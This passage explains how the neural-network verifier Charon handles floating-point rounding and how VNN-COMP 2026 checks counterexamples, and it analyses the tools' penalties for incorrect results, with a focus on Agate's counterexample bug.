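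Charon's δ loosens the test for counterexamples, but a proof still needs only a positive margin, however small, so δ does not protect proofs from rounding. If a user knows that rounding changes the deployed program's margin by at most η, they could run Charon on F − η instead of F. A proof would then also cover the deployed program, because the real margin would be above η everywhere. With η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, a reported violation would mean only that the margin at the returned point is at most 0.011. Finding a valid η is difficult because it depends on the hardware and the order of operations.

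### How VNN-COMP 2026 checked counterexamples

Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints by a small tolerance, so a true property could be judged violated. For example, if the margin is 1.00005 − x on [0, 1], its minimum is 0.00005 and the property holds. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit x = 1.0001, where the margin is −0.00005, and both "holds" and "violated" would count as correct.

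Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. Ladner and colleagues run the network on this input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and check the outputs. If the outputs violate the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but the counterexample cannot be used to penalise another tool that reported "holds".

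Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. In the example, x = 1 lies in the region and its margin of 0.00005 is within the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, so how a borderline point is classified can depend on numerical details.

This rule would also affect a δ-complete verifier such as Charon. If Charon ran with δ = 0.01 and returned a point with a margin of 0.005, it would be working as intended, but the answer would count as incorrect and Charon would lose 150 points. A δ well below 10⁻⁴ would usually avoid the penalty.

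### Incorrect answers in 2026

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the regular track. The penalty counts combine false "holds" answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they are not counts of false proofs.

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
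| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

NeuralSAT and nnenum received more than 90% of their penalties on safeNLP, which suggests that each had a specific problem there. The stricter rule for inputs may have contributed. If a box's upper limit is 0.1, a tool that stores it in single precision gets about 0.1000000015, just outside the box. The published results do not show whether this happened.

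Agate's developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made them invalid. The results support this explanation, since Agate received no credit for any counterexample and its 661 penalties on safeNLP almost match the 662 false properties there. If its attack found real counterexamples in most of these cases, the bug turned correct answers into penalties.

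The bug may not explain every error. At least 14 of Agate's penalties were for properties that α,β-CROWN proved, so Agate must have reported violations where none exist. If Agate had given valid counterexamples for the other 941, it would have solved 1,195 instances instead of 254. Its score of zero is therefore weak evidence about its method, which runs an attack in parallel with interval analysis and input splitting.
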